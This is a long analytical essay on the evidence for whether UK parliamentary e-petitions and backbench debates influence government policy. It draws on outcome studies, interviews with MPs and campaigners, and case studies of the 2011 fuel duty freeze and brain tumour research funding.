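One research team did record what the government went on to do. It took all 460 petitions with at least 10,000 signatures from the 2017 to 2019 Parliament, and searched laws, government decisions, official reports and the press up to the end of 2022 to see whether each demand had come about. One researcher judged each petition, a second repeated the work, and the team of four then agreed on every verdict.

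| Petitions | Number | Demand met |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 99,999 signatures | 384 | 22% |
| 100,000 signatures or more | 76 | 20% |
| Asked for a change in policy | 427 | 19% |
| Asked to keep an existing policy | 33 | 52% |

About a fifth of these petitioners got what they wanted, but many of them wanted what the government already intended to do. One successful petition called for voters to show identification at elections, which the Conservatives had promised in their 2017 manifesto. Among demands on subjects that the manifesto covered, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) were about 15 times higher if the party supported the demand than if it opposed it. After allowing for whether the manifesto covered the subject, the odds were about 35 times higher for petitions that received a favourable written reply than for those that received a hostile one. But a department that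 writes a favourable reply is often describing its own plans, in which case the reply predicts the result without causing it.

Petitions that the government resisted are more informative. Of the 161 petitions where the manifesto did not mention the subject and the department's reply opposed the demand, three later succeeded, none of them among the 20 largest. Where both the manifesto and the reply opposed the demand, 7 or 8 per cent succeeded, including petitions to restore bursaries for student nurses and to stop fracking. Governments rarely reverse themselves after a petition, and nurses' unions and opponents of fracking had also been campaigning in other ways.

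Petitions to keep an existing policy did much better, at 52 per cent. The team saw this as evidence that people who defend the current rules are more effective lobbyists, as researchers have found in the United States. Some of the difference comes from how success is measured, because a petition against change counts as successful whenever ministers do nothing, which is how governments respond to most proposals. The 52 per cent is also rather uncertain because there were only 33 such petitions.

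Comparing large and small petitions gives the most direct evidence on debates, since few small petitions get one. The team found almost no difference in success between the two groups and concluded that debates have little bearing on whether the government meets a demand. The data don't quite support that. With only 76 large petitions, the margin of error runs from debates cutting the success rate by about 12 percentage points to raising it by about 8. A rise of 8 points would matter to a campaigner who starts with a one in five chance. The two groups also asked for different things. Large petitions may attract so many people because the government is firmly opposed, as with the 4.15 million who signed for a second referendum on the European Union.

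The team also compared pairs of petitions that made the same demand. A petition for drivers to check the microchips of cats they had run over got more than 10,000 signatures, and a later version passed 100,000. The government treated both alike, as it did with nearly all such pairs. But the outcomes could match even if the extra signatures mattered. If the larger petition had persuaded ministers to change the law, the smaller one's demand would also have been met, and the team would have recorded two successes.

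There seems to be no similar study of petitions since 2019. Martin (2025) observed in *Who speaks and who listens?*, a thesis on campaigners and Parliament, that research on parliamentary e-petitions has dealt mostly with the systems' design and procedures.

### Petitions just above and just below 100,000

A better test would compare petitions that just reached 100,000 signatures with petitions that just missed. A petition with 101,000 signatures has about as much support as one with 99,000, but is far more likely to get a debate. If the government met noticeably more demands from petitions just above the threshold than from those just below it, the debates would be the most likely reason. Some of the data are already public, because the Petitions Committee has published final signature totals for petitions that it considered and reported to the House in the 2024 to 2026 session. One of these,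 a petition to decriminalise abortion, closed in May 2025 with 103,653.

Campaigners know about the 100,000-signature threshold too, so the organisers of a well-run petition with 97,000 signatures and a week to go will email everyone they know. On the present site, the number of petitions drops abruptly above 10,000 signatures and again above 100,000. Vidgen and Yasseri suggested that creators campaign less, or people see less reason to sign, once a petition has reached its target. If the better organised campaigns pass 100,000 and the others don't, the two groups differ in organisation, which could itself sway ministers. A researcher could check for this by looking for an unusual cluster of petitions just above 100,000.

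There are also too few petitions close to 100,000 signatures to measure the effect of a debate reliably. Castel counted 180 with more than 100,000 in eight years, and some of those had far more. If the government met 20 per cent of demands without a debate and 30 per cent with one, a researcher would need about 290 petitions on each side of the line to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Even if debates doubled the success rate to 40 per cent, the researcher would need about 80 on each side, all close to 100,000 signatures. Many more petitions fall near the 10,000 line, but comparing them would test the effect of a written reply rather than a debate.

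The committee doesn't apply the threshold strictly, either. Castel found debates on petitions with 99,909 and 89,802 signatures, and no debates on some petitions with more than 100,000. Researchers can allow for this by measuring how much crossing the threshold raises the chance of a debate, though this makes the result less precise. Their estimate would also include the effect of any publicity that comes from passing 100,000.

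When researchers count policy changes that follow a petition, it is not obvious which date they should start from. According to UK Parliament, a petition for offshore detention of illegal migrants passed 100,000 signatures on 15 September 2025, and MPs debated it on 13 July 2026. Between those dates, the Home Secretary announced what the government called the most sweeping asylum reforms in a generation, though they did not include offshore detention. Those reforms would count as a possible result of the petition only if the researcher started from the date it passed the threshold rather than the date of the debate.

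General elections provide another possible comparison, because they close petitions early and can prevent debates that would otherwise have taken place. In 2015 a petition to put Regorafenib back on the Cancer Drugs Fund's list of medicines reached 100,000 signatures about a month before the site closed for the election. Castel found no sign of a government reply or a debate. NHS England put the drug back on the list in June after a review, but Castel could not tell how far the petition and the publicity around it had helped. One case like this can show that a debate wasn't necessary. Estimating how often debates help would require many interrupted petitions, and a way to separate the loss of the debate from everything else that changes at an election.

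### The Speaker's ballot

The weekly ballot for debates in Westminster Hall avoids the problem of well-organised campaigns. If chance alone picks the winners, their subjects should on average be no more popular or easier to act on than the losers'. A researcher could take a year's entries and later compare the share of winners' and losers' requests that the government had met. This would be about as close to a randomised trial as Parliament allows. If anyone has carried out such a study, it is not well known.

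The researcher would need the losing entries as well as the winning ones. When several MPs enter the same subject, it has several chances of being drawn, and such subjects probably have the most support. So the researcher should compare winning and losing subjects that had the same number of entries.

Losers can try again or go to the Backbench Business Committee, so the most determined MPs tend to get a debate eventually. If the researcher counted them as winners, the winning group would include more of the persistent MPs, who may be better at influencing ministers anyway. It would be safer to keep everyone in the group where the first draw put them, but many of the "losers" would also have had a debate later, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

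Deciding what counts as success would also be difficult. A title like "rural bus services" contains no request for the government to grant or refuse. The researcher could ask MPs before the draw what they wanted from the minister, but they might name something they already expected to get. Many might want only a meeting or an answer about a local road. Success would then be common but would be weak evidence of influence on national policy. Balloted debates are also short and have no petition behind them, so even if they changed nothing, a well-attended three-hour debate on a petition with a million signatures might still have an effect.

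## What MPs, ministers, officials and petitioners say

Counts of outcomes leave out the conversations around a debate, so some researchers have asked the people who took part. For *The Backbench Business Committee 15 years on*, Leston-Bandeira and Thompson (2026) spent two years reading transcripts of backbench debates since 2010 and interviewing MPs, ministers and officials, though they don't say how many people they interviewed. They concluded that only a few of the debates had led to explicit policy changes, and thought the best example was the 2011 debate that put a referendum on EU membership back on the political agenda. More often, an MP used a debate as part of a longer campaign, alongside parliamentary questions, petitions or a private member's bill, as Robert Halfon did over hospital parking charges.

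Many of these campaigns were linked to all-party parliamentary groups, in which MPs and peers with a shared interest work together. Daniel Francis, who co-chairs a new group for wheelchair users, applied in January 2026 for a debate on creating an independent body to review wheelchair provision. A group like this can keep pressing ministers long after the debate, so if it succeeds, even its members may not know how much the debate contributed.

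### How much a debate tells a minister

Getting a debate from the Backbench Business Committee is weak evidence that backbenchers feel strongly about a subject. In the Parliament of 2019 to 2024, MPs made over 400 oral representations to the committee and asked for 334 debates. Leston-Bandeira and Thompson found no case in which it turned an applicant down. The committee publishes no list of applications, so earlier rejections can't be ruled out, but an MP who appeared in person was almost certain to get a place in the queue for a debate. Former chairs told the researchers that they had sometimes struggled to find enough applicants to fill the debate slots in Westminster Hall.

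When the committee grants a debate, a minister therefore learns little more than that an MP wanted one and found enough signatures. Even the number of signatures can overstate support. Jess Brown-Fuller, a member of the committee, signed an application for a debate on alcohol and cancer so that it would have enough opposition backers.

How much ministers can learn from a request also depends on who makes it. Jim Shannon of the Democratic Unionist Party requested 44 debates in that Parliament and made a tenth of all the representations, so ministers could hardly tell from his requests which subjects he cared about most. Of the 191 MPs who appeared before the committee, 103 made only one representation in the whole Parliament. A request from one of them is better evidence that the subject matters to the MP, although it might also have been a favour to someone in a campaign group.

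Ministers can probably learn more from which MPs attend, because attending takes up an afternoon. But MPs attend for different reasons. *The value of 'between-election' political participation* (Matthews, 2021) reports a survey in which 81 per cent of MPs said they had attended petition debates because the topic interested them personally, and the same share said constituents had written to them about it. An MP who attends mainly to satisfy constituents may do so by making a speech and have no intention of voting against the government later.

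### What MPs expect of petitions

Starting in November 2018, Felicity Matthews, a political scientist at the University of Sheffield, invited every MP to take part in that survey, and 64 replied. Between May and August 2019 she interviewed 15 MPs and 17 officials, most of them parliamentary staff. The MPs who answered the survey thought petitions were much better at getting attention than at changing policy.

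| Statement about e-petitions | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are a useful way for the public to make concerns heard | 66% | 26% | 8% |
| They let the public influence Parliament's agenda | 51% | 17% | 29% |
| They have an effect on government policymaking | 23% | 36% | 41% |
| They do not engage all members of the public equally | 66% | 26% | 4% |
| They risk capture by organised interests | 61% | 23% | 11% |

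(Some rows add up to less than 100 per cent because a few MPs answered "don't know".)

Only about 15 of the 64 MPs who replied thought that petitions affected policy. Those 64 were one in ten of all MPs, and 79 per cent of them had taken part in a petition debate, so they may have been keener on petitions than their colleagues. If so, the share of all MPs who thought petitions affected policy was probably even smaller.

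Outside the debates, petitions can reach ministers through parliamentary questions, all-party groups and select committee inquiries, but most MPs in the survey had not used these routes. Thirty per cent had tabled a parliamentary question inspired by a petition, and 28 per cent had discussed one in an all-party group. None of the select committee members who replied could recall their committee basing an inquiry on a petition.

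In the interviews, MPs complained that petitions raise hopes that Parliament then disappoints. One had seen angry tweets from people who seemed to think the government would "cave in" because MPs had debated their petition. Another described the usual response to petitioners as "there, there, we've heard you. Now, clear off." Several blamed campaign groups, which email petitions to large lists of supporters and can mislead them about what signing will achieve.

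Many also worried that petitions amplify people who are already vocal. One MP was confident that local signatures on the 2019 petition to cancel Brexit had come from the half of the city that "is constantly emailing us". If so, the MP learned little from them. Money can also help a petition gain signatures. In *E-petitioning Parliament* (Martin, 2025), a campaigner said that signatures surged while the campaign was paying for Facebook advertisements.

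Several of these MPs still valued debates as a chance to press a minister in person. One said that ministers would question their officials beforehand because they "need to be on solid ground". This suggests that a debate can have an effect before it starts, although a minister may use the preparation to defend the existing policy better.

### What petitioners get from MPs

Between July 2023 and March 2024, Lauren Martin, also at Sheffield, interviewed 16 people who had created or campaigned for five animal welfare petitions, along with six MPs and a peer who had supported them. Most of the petitioners had already been campaigning and turned to a petition because they felt they had tried everything else.

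The petitioners cared less about the official thresholds than about finding one or two MPs who would keep helping. One petitioner emailed all 650 MPs. Another spent days at a time in Portcullis House, where many MPs have their offices, trying to meet them in person. Since most MPs answer only their own constituents, campaigners also approached them on Twitter. Those who won a debate had all spoken beforehand to the MP who would open it, and one recalled the MP asking "what questions I want them to ask and what I want out of ...".

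The campaigns continued after the debates. Three petitioners worked with an MP on a private member's bill, but none of the bills had progressed when Martin interviewed them. Two met frequently with ministers and civil servants at the environment department. Another worked with a peer, and the two were still lobbying the department after the government changed in 2024. One of the five petitions led to an amendment to existing legislation. Martin picked petitions that already had at least 10,000 signatures and represented a range of activity in and outside Parliament, so one in five can't be used as a success rate for petitions in general. She also warned that animal welfare campaigns may differ from others.

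The petitioners and the MPs disagreed about what the petition itself had added. One petitioner called having a petition "campaigning gold". An MP who had supported a petition said, "I don't think the petition changed much, if anything", and credited the organiser, who had lobbied the MP personally. All 15 MPs who spoke to Matthews likewise stressed the value of contact with individual constituents, and one said that a person who came to see them was more likely to hold their interest than a petition.

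Both accounts could be right. A petition gives its organiser a reason to contact MPs and a signature count to show them, and an MP who remembers only the meeting may overlook the petition that led to it. Martin's study didn't include similar campaigners who lobbied MPs without a petition, so it can't show whether the petition was necessary. But her interviews suggest that researchers who look only at what the minister said in the debate will miss much of what petitioners gain.

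### A safety valve, or slow pressure?

Some people think petitions mainly let the public vent. One MP told Matthews that they act as a "lightning conductor", because people feel they are having a say while the government commits to nothing. Others think petitions change policy slowly. Leston-Bandeira called policy change "a drip-drip process" of identifying problems, campaigning about them and applying pressure at the right time.

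One large set of tweets suggests that petition debates don't leave people calmer, which counts against the idea that petitions work as a safety valve. *Do Parliamentary Debates of e-Petitions Enhance Public Engagement With Parliament?* (Asher, Leston-Bandeira and Spaiser, 2019) draws on 34,822 tweets about 28 petition debates and five related events between March 2016 and May 2017. It focuses on a petition to ban driven grouse shooting, in which people drive the birds towards a line of guns. The Petitions Committee questioned the petition's creator, Mark Avery, and other witnesses on both sides on 18 October 2016, and MPs debated the petition on 31 October.

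Twitter users reacted very differently to the evidence session and the debate. During the evidence session, they mostly passed on facts and arguments, and their tweets used more positive language than the session itself. The emotional language in tweets about the debate was mostly negative, including words such as "frustrating" and "appalling". Many people complained that MPs had spent far more time on the case against a ban than on the case for one.

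Some of this anger arose because most speakers in the debate rejected the petition against grouse shooting, which many of the people tweeting supported. The researchers used software to guess each user's views from their Twitter profile. It classified 925 of the 2,704 people who tweeted about the debate as opponents of grouse shooting and only 161 as supporters, and could not classify the rest. Only 761 people tweeted about the evidence session, so the calmer tone of those tweets may also have come from a different mix of users. But Asher and colleagues found a similar contrast between the evidence session and the debate on the meningitis B vaccine, which makes it more likely that the format mattered. Petitioners can make their own case at an evidence session, but in a debate they depend on MPs to make it.

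Leeds Institute for Data Analytics' *Assessing the effectiveness of the e-petition procedure through Twitter conversations*, a summary of early results, suggested that e-petitions may be undermining trust in political institutions. The tweets can't establish that, because they only recorded how people reacted over three days, and the researchers did not measure anyone's trust before or after. The anger in the tweets does show that a debate can add to people's frustration. The petitioner in Leston-Bandeira's study who felt that a poor debate had set the cause back also called it "not worth it", and complained that the MP who opened it had undermined the petition from the start.

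Martin's petitioners had not been placated either, since all of their campaigns were still going when she spoke to them. But organisers are the people least likely to stop, and a safety valve would work mainly on the far larger number who sign and do nothing more. The debate on the huge petition for a second EU referendum drew only six tweets from four users under its official hashtag, though many people no doubt argued about Brexit under other hashtags. None of these researchers followed ordinary signatories to see whether signing made them less likely to write to their MP or join a campaign, so the central claim of the safety-valve argument remains untested.

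In November 2025 the Hansard Society asked four past and present chairs of the Petitions Committee, Helen Jones, Catherine McKinnell, Cat Smith and Jamie Stone, whether petitions change government policy. McKinnell had also been an education minister, and had answered a petition debate on teaching children about grief. As a backbencher she had led campaigns in Parliament for petitioners, some of them parents whose children had died, who wanted schools to teach suicide prevention and water safety. She worked on both subjects in government, and they are now in the curriculum for relationships, sex and health education.

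In McKinnell's account, petitioners persuaded her when she was a backbencher, and years later she was the minister responsible. Influence this slow is easy to miss. The petitioners' influence also depended on luck, since her party had to win an election and she had to get that job. She did not say what the department would have done without the petitions. Any minister might have added the two subjects, and her own commitment may have mattered more than the signatures.

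McKinnell also said that petitions can reach the Prime Minister because the chair of the Petitions Committee sits on the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs that questions the Prime Minister a few times a year. During the pandemic she used this route to ask Boris Johnson about food for poor children, quoting the footballer Marcus Rashford. Matthews (2022) writes in *Between Everyday Politics and Political Elites* that publicity for Rashford's petition, which had 1.1 million signatures, pressured the government into supporting low-income families. It is hard to separate the petition's effect from that of Rashford's fame, which would have brought him publicity anyway.

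The chairs thought petitioners valued being heard even when they lost. Jones recalled some women who wanted earlier cervical screening after a friend had died of cancer. She told them she couldn't support the petition because doctors advised that screening younger women produces too many false alarms. They were upset, but later wrote to say they understood. Leston-Bandeira and Thompson likewise told the Modernisation Committee in July 2026 that ordinary petitioners care most about being acknowledged and listened to. This is a kinder version of the safety valve, because the women accepted the outcome after hearing the reasons for it rather than after venting their anger.

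Whether the safety-valve or the slow-pressure account fits better seems to depend on the petition. Leston-Bandeira thought the safety valve was clearest in protest petitions, such as those against Donald Trump's state visit or for a vote of no confidence in the Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt. Ministers could hardly grant such demands without humiliating themselves. The better examples of slow pressure concern narrower subjects on which the parties didn't disagree much, such as water safety lessons. Most also had a persistent campaigner and a sympathetic MP.

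### What participants can and cannot know

Interviews can reveal contacts that leave no trace in Hansard. Jones said that when her committee decided to hold its first inquiry, on brain tumour research, the Deputy Leader of the House told her the government did not want it to go ahead. She replied that she served the House, not the government. The objection may have been procedural, since nobody had planned for the committee to hold inquiries, but it suggests that someone in government thought an inquiry would be more troublesome than a debate. Leston-Bandeira and Thompson also note that MPs and petitioners can talk to the minister before and after a Westminster Hall debate. A minister might make a concession in one of those conversations that nobody would later connect to the debate.

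People are much less reliable about why someone else made a decision. Stone said he "would imagine" that some departments dread certain petitions. He knows how his committee chooses debates, but he was guessing how departments react. An official told Matthews they were "reasonably sure" that the minister in the brain tumour debate had been so moved that he announced something that wasn't in his speech. The minister's draft could show whether he added the announcement, but only he could explain why. Few of the people in these studies had ever decided how the government should respond to a debate, except for McKinnell and the ministers Leston-Bandeira and Thompson interviewed.

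Most of them also had reasons to exaggerate. Campaigners need to convince their supporters that the effort was worthwhile, and the chairs were marking the committee's tenth anniversary. The MPs who said that a good relationship with an MP matters most were praising themselves. Others have reasons to play down a petition's influence. Ministers may not want to look as if they gave in to pressure, and MPs who want to protect their link with constituents may resent a system that bypasses them.

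Ministers' public statements have similar problems. In a 2019 debate on the online abuse of disabled people, the minister said she had been "very affected by some of the things that I had heard", and promised to involve disabled people in the government's plans to regulate social media. A parliamentary official had told Matthews that accounts from people with direct experience can shift the government more than "hours and hours of expert testimony". The minister's words seem to support this, though ministers are expected to sound moved on such occasions. Matthews, who had spent a year observing the committee during its inquiry, still considered its direct influence on the government's plans "moot".

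Testimony is more convincing when it is specific enough to check. Two of Martin's petitioners had frequent meetings at the environment department, but the meetings alone do not show that officials took their advice. There is better evidence that another of the campaigns had an effect. In a policy paper, the government said that, following the petitioners' campaign, it was reviewing the databases of microchipped pets and considering reforms.

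## Motions put to a vote, and decisions on money

When MPs vote, Hansard records the wording of the motion and the name of every MP on each side. Decisions on tax and spending also have dates and sums that anyone can check. If backbench debates change policy, the evidence should be easiest to find in debates that could end in a vote or in which MPs asked for money.

Such votes have become less common. The Wright Committee wanted backbenchers to put definite proposals to the House, and at first they often did. In the Backbench Business Committee's first two years, 63 per cent of its debates in the Chamber were on motions that MPs could vote on. Over the two years to December 2025, the share was 25 per cent, according to Bob Blackman's statement in Hansard's *Backbench Business Committee* (2025). He added that MPs hardly ever vote even on these motions, which are "normally nodded through",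 meaning that the House agrees to them because nobody objects when the chair puts the question.

### Why backbenchers stopped asking for votes

The day of the week is part of the explanation. UK Parliament's *Seeking views on the work of the Backbench Business Committee* records that by 2014 most backbench debates took place on Thursday afternoons, after the whips' business for the week had ended. MPs like to leave for their constituencies on Thursdays, and Tom Fleming told the Modernisation Committee that this discourages them from proposing motions that might keep colleagues at Westminster for a vote. Blackman followed the same reasoning when he suggested to that committee that some debates could move to earlier in the week, last 90 minutes and have no votable motion, so that MPs who wanted to leave could do so.

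In evidence from April 2026, the Backbench Business Committee said that attendance usually depends more on timing than on the subject or whether there is a substantive motion. When it held a debate on special educational needs on a Monday that month, 40 MPs registered to speak and 23 took part. The committee had asked the government for a fixed share of Mondays, Tuesdays and Wednesdays. The government refused in a response published in March, saying that "Thursday is a sitting day like any other in the week" (Backbench Business Committee, 2026).

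The whips are another reason. Sir David Natzler found it hard to imagine them welcoming regular free votes, in which parties let MPs decide for themselves. He also doubted that every vote is worth having. He said the motions that London's elected assembly keeps passing on behalf of Londoners, usually by 13 votes to 11, don't really express anything. But he suggested that MPs could debate a motion on a Thursday and vote on it another day. Evans still wanted more substantive motions, and Blackman wrote for PoliticsHome in 2025 that he hoped for more debates on subjects that divide MPs.

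Having fewer votes doesn't necessarily make debates less influential. Louise Thompson told the June 2026 hearing that ministers are much more likely to make policy commitments in Westminster Hall, where votes can't take place, than in the Chamber, although the commitments are small. This may have more to do with the subjects debated than with the venue. Leston-Bandeira and Thompson found that MPs tend to choose Westminster Hall for local or niche issues, and a minister can grant a narrow request more easily than a broad one.

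### The request for written replies

The Backbench Business Committee also attributed the decline to MPs' assumption that the government will ignore whatever they agree. In its report of 16 December, the Committee (2025) asked the government to respond in writing within two months whenever the House agrees a substantive motion in backbench time, and to set out what it plans to do.

The government replied on 13 February 2026 and made no such commitment. It said that a minister can best explain the government's position when closing the debate, and that ministers would announce any later decisions "in the usual way". But the minister gives that speech before the House decides on the motion, so it can't be a response to the decision. The government does reply in writing to committee reports, and even to petitions with 10,000 signatures. Its refusal took 59 days.

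The committee had asked for something similar a decade earlier. Natascha Engel, its first chair, wanted ministers to make a written statement after a vote on a backbench motion, according to UK Parliament's *Steps to restrict backbench power must be resisted* (2015). She warned that if ministers ignored the votes, people's expectations would be raised "only to be dashed". But her committee did not want the motions to bind the government. It argued that the whips would then tell MPs how to vote and defeat every motion, and backbenchers would lose the freedom to explore a subject.

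A written reply carries less of that risk, but it would not force ministers to act. A department could refuse a motion in writing, just as it refuses most petitions. The main benefit would be a record of promises. MPs could follow these up, and researchers could compare them with what the government later did, as Benton and Russell did for select committees. The committee suggested in 2015 that select committees could do some of this checking when they question ministers. If the government had not acted, the MP who proposed the motion could propose another.

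### Losing a vote and getting the policy

In some well-known cases from the early 2010s, the government's next step bore little relation to what the House had decided.

| Motion | What the House did | What the government did next |
|---|---|---|
| EU referendum, 24 October 2011 | Rejected it, 483 to 111 | The Prime Minister promised a referendum 15 months later |
| Fuel prices, 15 November 2011 | Agreed to it without a vote | Put off a tax rise two weeks later |
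| Suspending the badger cull, 25 October 2012 | Agreed to it, 147 to 28 | Went ahead with a cull |
| Fuel duty, 12 November 2012 (an Opposition motion) | Rejected it | Cancelled the tax rise three weeks later |

These cases are famous partly because their outcomes were unusual, so they can't show that a government defeat makes a change in policy more likely. But they suggest that ministers care less about the result than about how their own MPs behave. Only about 175 of 650 MPs voted on the badger cull. Ministers could ignore the result because, with so few voting, it did not show that they would lose if the whips told all their MPs to turn up.

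The EU motion called for a referendum on whether to stay in, leave, or renegotiate the terms of membership. David Cameron, the Conservative Prime Minister, ordered his MPs to oppose it, and the Labour and Liberal Democrat leaders opposed it too, so it had no chance of passing. But 81 Conservatives defied him, in what was then their party's largest rebellion over Europe. In January 2013, Cameron promised a referendum on leaving the EU if his party won the next election. Leston-Bandeira and Thompson claim only that the debate put a referendum back on the political agenda, not that it caused the 2016 referendum.

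The rebellion showed Cameron how many of his MPs would vote against him, which a general debate could not have done. If the motion had been that the House "has considered" EU membership, the same MPs could have made the same speeches, and he could have hoped that most of them would still support him in a vote. MPs who disobey the whips can lose the chance of promotion, so the 81 votes were much better evidence of strong feeling than the signatures on an application for a debate.

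Other factors could also have influenced Cameron in the 15 months between the debate and his promise. The UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the EU, was gaining support from Conservative voters, and the debt crisis in the eurozone had raised the prospect of new EU treaties. The rebels held their views before the debate and kept pressing them afterwards. Without a vote in October 2011, they would probably have found another occasion to show their numbers. The debate may well have made Cameron take them seriously sooner, but it is much less clear that his promise depended on it.

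### What the committee claimed for 2010 to 2015

UK Parliament's 2015 announcement cites academic research for three policy changes: a change to BBC World Service funding, the release of documents on the Hillsborough disaster, and the freezing of fuel duty. It adds, without naming any research, that debates on prisoners' voting rights, arms to Syria and the future of town centres "can also be said to have influenced" policy. It does not include the EU debate among these examples. The committee had a reason to present its record favourably, since it was resisting attempts to restrict its powers.

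Some of these claims are weaker than they look. MPs supported the existing ban on prisoners voting, and the debate may have discouraged ministers from relaxing it, but the law would also have stayed the same if ministers had lost interest. Another debate concerned Hillsborough, where a crush at a football ground in 1989 killed 97 Liverpool supporters. An MP who had taken part told the House the following March that the debate had "consolidated the growing view" that the disaster needed open examination (Hansard, *Backbench Business Committee Debate*, 2012). By this account, opinion was already moving towards releasing the records before the debate.

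Foster's independent study of the committee's first session, *Going 'Where Angels Fear to Tread'* (2015), used parliamentary records and interviews, and concluded that the committee had made a "significant impact". His summary lists effects on Parliament, none of which requires a change in policy: it became clearer how the House chose subjects for debate, the debates were more relevant, and MPs had a better way to hold the government to account.

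### Fuel duty, 2011

The fuel duty freeze is the easiest change on the list to test, because the request, the debate and the decision all have known dates. In the March 2011 Budget the Chancellor, George Osborne, cut the tax on petrol and diesel by a penny a litre and cancelled a series of above-inflation rises. He also delayed that April's inflation-linked rise until January 2012, and the following year's until August 2012.

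Robert Halfon, a Conservative backbencher, and the campaign group FairFuelUK then started a petition, *Cheaper Petrol and Diesel*, against the two remaining rises. It also called for a mechanism to smooth out changes in pump prices, pressure on oil companies to pass on lower oil prices, and a commission to look at competition and ways of cutting fuel taxes. When the petition passed 100,000 signatures, the government defended its plans in a reply. It listed the help motorists had already received and warned that abandoning its plan for the public finances could push up interest rates. The petition eventually collected 148,373 signatures.

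On 1 November 2011, Halfon asked the Backbench Business Committee for a debate, and it was held on 15 November, according to UK Parliament's *Debate on fuel prices supported by an E-petition* (2011). If the waiting list had been as long as in 2026, the January rise would probably have taken effect before the debate.

His motion asked for less than the petition. It called on ministers to "consider" the effect of higher fuel taxes and whether a way to stabilise prices was feasible, but it did not ask them to cancel the January rise. Halfon told the House (Hansard, 2011) that he had worded it to win as much support as possible, and 116 MPs signed it. In the same debate, the Labour MP Dave Watts called it "wishy-washy", and Labour's spokesman, Owen Smith, called it "Whip-friendly". Halfon still demanded in his speech that the government scrap the rises. A tougher motion would probably have won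 fewer signatures and led to a fight with the whips, but ministers could accept the mild one without promising anything.

Chloe Smith, the Treasury minister who replied, said that tax changes were for the Budget and that "Today is to listen." The Independent reported that another Treasury minister, David Gauke, had told BBC radio that there was no "great pot of money". Smith also told MPs that the motion was wrong about a £1 billion fall in fuel duty receipts. The House then agreed to the motion without a vote. Ministers may therefore let a motion through without accepting its facts or intending to act on it.

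Two weeks later, on 29 November, Osborne gave way in the Autumn Statement, the Chancellor's other main economic announcement of the year. He said he could "cancel" the January rise and limit the one in August to 3p, in a passage quoted in Halfon's *Fuelling the recovery*. He did this by moving the January rise of 3.02p to 1 August 2012 and dropping the separate rise due then, according to BusinessCar's *Fuel duty rise deferred* (2011). The government later postponed the rise again, to January 2013, at a cost of about £550 million. It then cancelled the rise in the 2012 Autumn Statement, according to the *Finance Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013), so drivers never paid the increase that Halfon had petitioned against.

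In the Commons that day, Halfon again asked Osborne for a commission on fuel prices. Osborne thanked him warmly and praised his "dogged campaign", but did not mention a commission, according to Hansard's *Autumn Statement Debate* (2011).

### Did the fuel debate make the difference?

On the day of the debate, the journalist George Eaton (2011), in *Will Osborne cut fuel tax again?*, cited a report in *The Times* that Cameron was already thinking about dropping the January rise. Eaton put the cost at about £1.5 billion and guessed that Osborne would be tempted to announce a cut on 29 November. The speeches therefore can't have given ministers the idea, but the petition and the list of signatures could have, since both came earlier. Of the MPs who signed, 83 were Conservatives, including, according to *The Independent*, Graham Brady, who chaired the 1922 Committee of Conservative backbenchers.

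Osborne might well have put off the rise anyway. He had delayed it once already, before the petition existed. The government changed its fuel duty plans at most Budgets and Autumn Statements after 2010, according to *Fuel duty rates and policy risks to our forecast* by the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster. Because such changes were so common, the delay is weak evidence that the petition had an effect. A minister's thanks to petitioners is also weak evidence of their influence.

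He also faced other pressures. Eaton pointed to polls in which the cost of petrol was among voters' biggest concerns, and to Labour's attacks on the government over the cost of living. KentOnline reported that the Road Haulage Association, the Freight Transport Association and the RAC supported FairFuelUK. The *Sun* and the *Daily Express* were campaigning too. In his own account of the victory, Halfon credits many of these allies. The petition and the debate were part of this campaign, so it makes little sense to ask how much each contributed separately, but we can ask the narrower question of whether the campaign would have won without the debate.

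A rough comparison comes from a year later, in November 2012, when Labour used its own debating time, rather than backbench time, to call for a delay to the rise due in January 2013. The government defeated the motion. Tax Journal (2012) reported that Conservative MPs were encouraged to vote with the government on the understanding that the Autumn Statement would probably postpone the rise. One of them, Peter Aldous (2012), told the House that he would oppose Labour's motion but that the time to scrap the rise was 5 December. He also said he had the impression that the Treasury was seriously studying FairFuelUK's latest report. Osborne cancelled the rise on 5 December.

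In 2012 the government gave way again, this time without a backbench debate on a petition. FairFuelUK and the unhappy Conservatives were present both times, so they are the more likely cause. It is also clearer how the pressure worked in 2012, because ministers needed their MPs' votes against Labour on the Monday and those MPs expected a concession in return. In 2011 the motion was so mild that the government did not need anyone's vote. The debate that year probably helped by showing ministers how many Conservatives wanted a change, but they already knew most of that from the list of signatures.

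### Brain tumour research

The brain tumour petition involved much less money, but it is a better test in one respect, because the government's first reply to it was dismissive, whereas Osborne had been postponing fuel duty rises before anyone petitioned him. Leston-Bandeira explains that dissatisfaction with the government's reply led the Petitions Committee to hold its first inquiry.

The government provided only £20 million of the £45 million announced in February 2018, to be spent over five years. The charity Cancer Research UK provided the other £25 million. Ministers doubled the government's share to £40 million in May 2018, after Tessa Jowell, a former Labour cabinet minister, died of brain cancer.

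Jowell's influence is the strongest rival explanation for the money. She spoke about her illness in the House of Lords in January 2018, a month before the first announcement, and her speech received wide publicity. The timing of the second announcement makes it hard to credit the extra £20 million to a petition from 2015. But her influence can't explain the working group, because the minister set it up after the debate in April 2016, before she fell ill. One plausible reading is that the petition and the inquiry gave the department a plan for brain tumour research, and her speech gave ministers a reason to fund it. If so, the petition mattered, but crediting it with the full £45 million, or even the government's first £20 million, would exaggerate its effect.

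The government was slow to spend the money. By early 2023, researchers had received only about £15 million of the £40 million, according to the all-party parliamentary group on brain tumours. Ministers replied that awards depended on researchers submitting good enough proposals. If they were right, the field was short of researchers as well as funds, and a promise of money could not quickly fix the shortage of researchers. The petition therefore looks more successful when judged by the funding announced than by the funding spent.

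MPs' persistence may have helped to keep the subject under discussion. The Petitions Committee called the Health Secretary back to give evidence in 2019, four years after its inquiry began. Thompson told the Modernisation Committee in June 2026 that MPs had debated brain cancer again the week before. This does not establish that the money would have moved more slowly without their persistence, but MPs could not have used a single debate in 2016 to check what happened to funds that ministers promised in 2018.

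### Spending on technology

Nobody seems to have traced a comparable decision on technology spending to a backbench or petition debate. The debates on the Post Office's Horizon computer system come closest, but in those MPs wanted compensation for people the system had harmed, not money to develop or test a technology.

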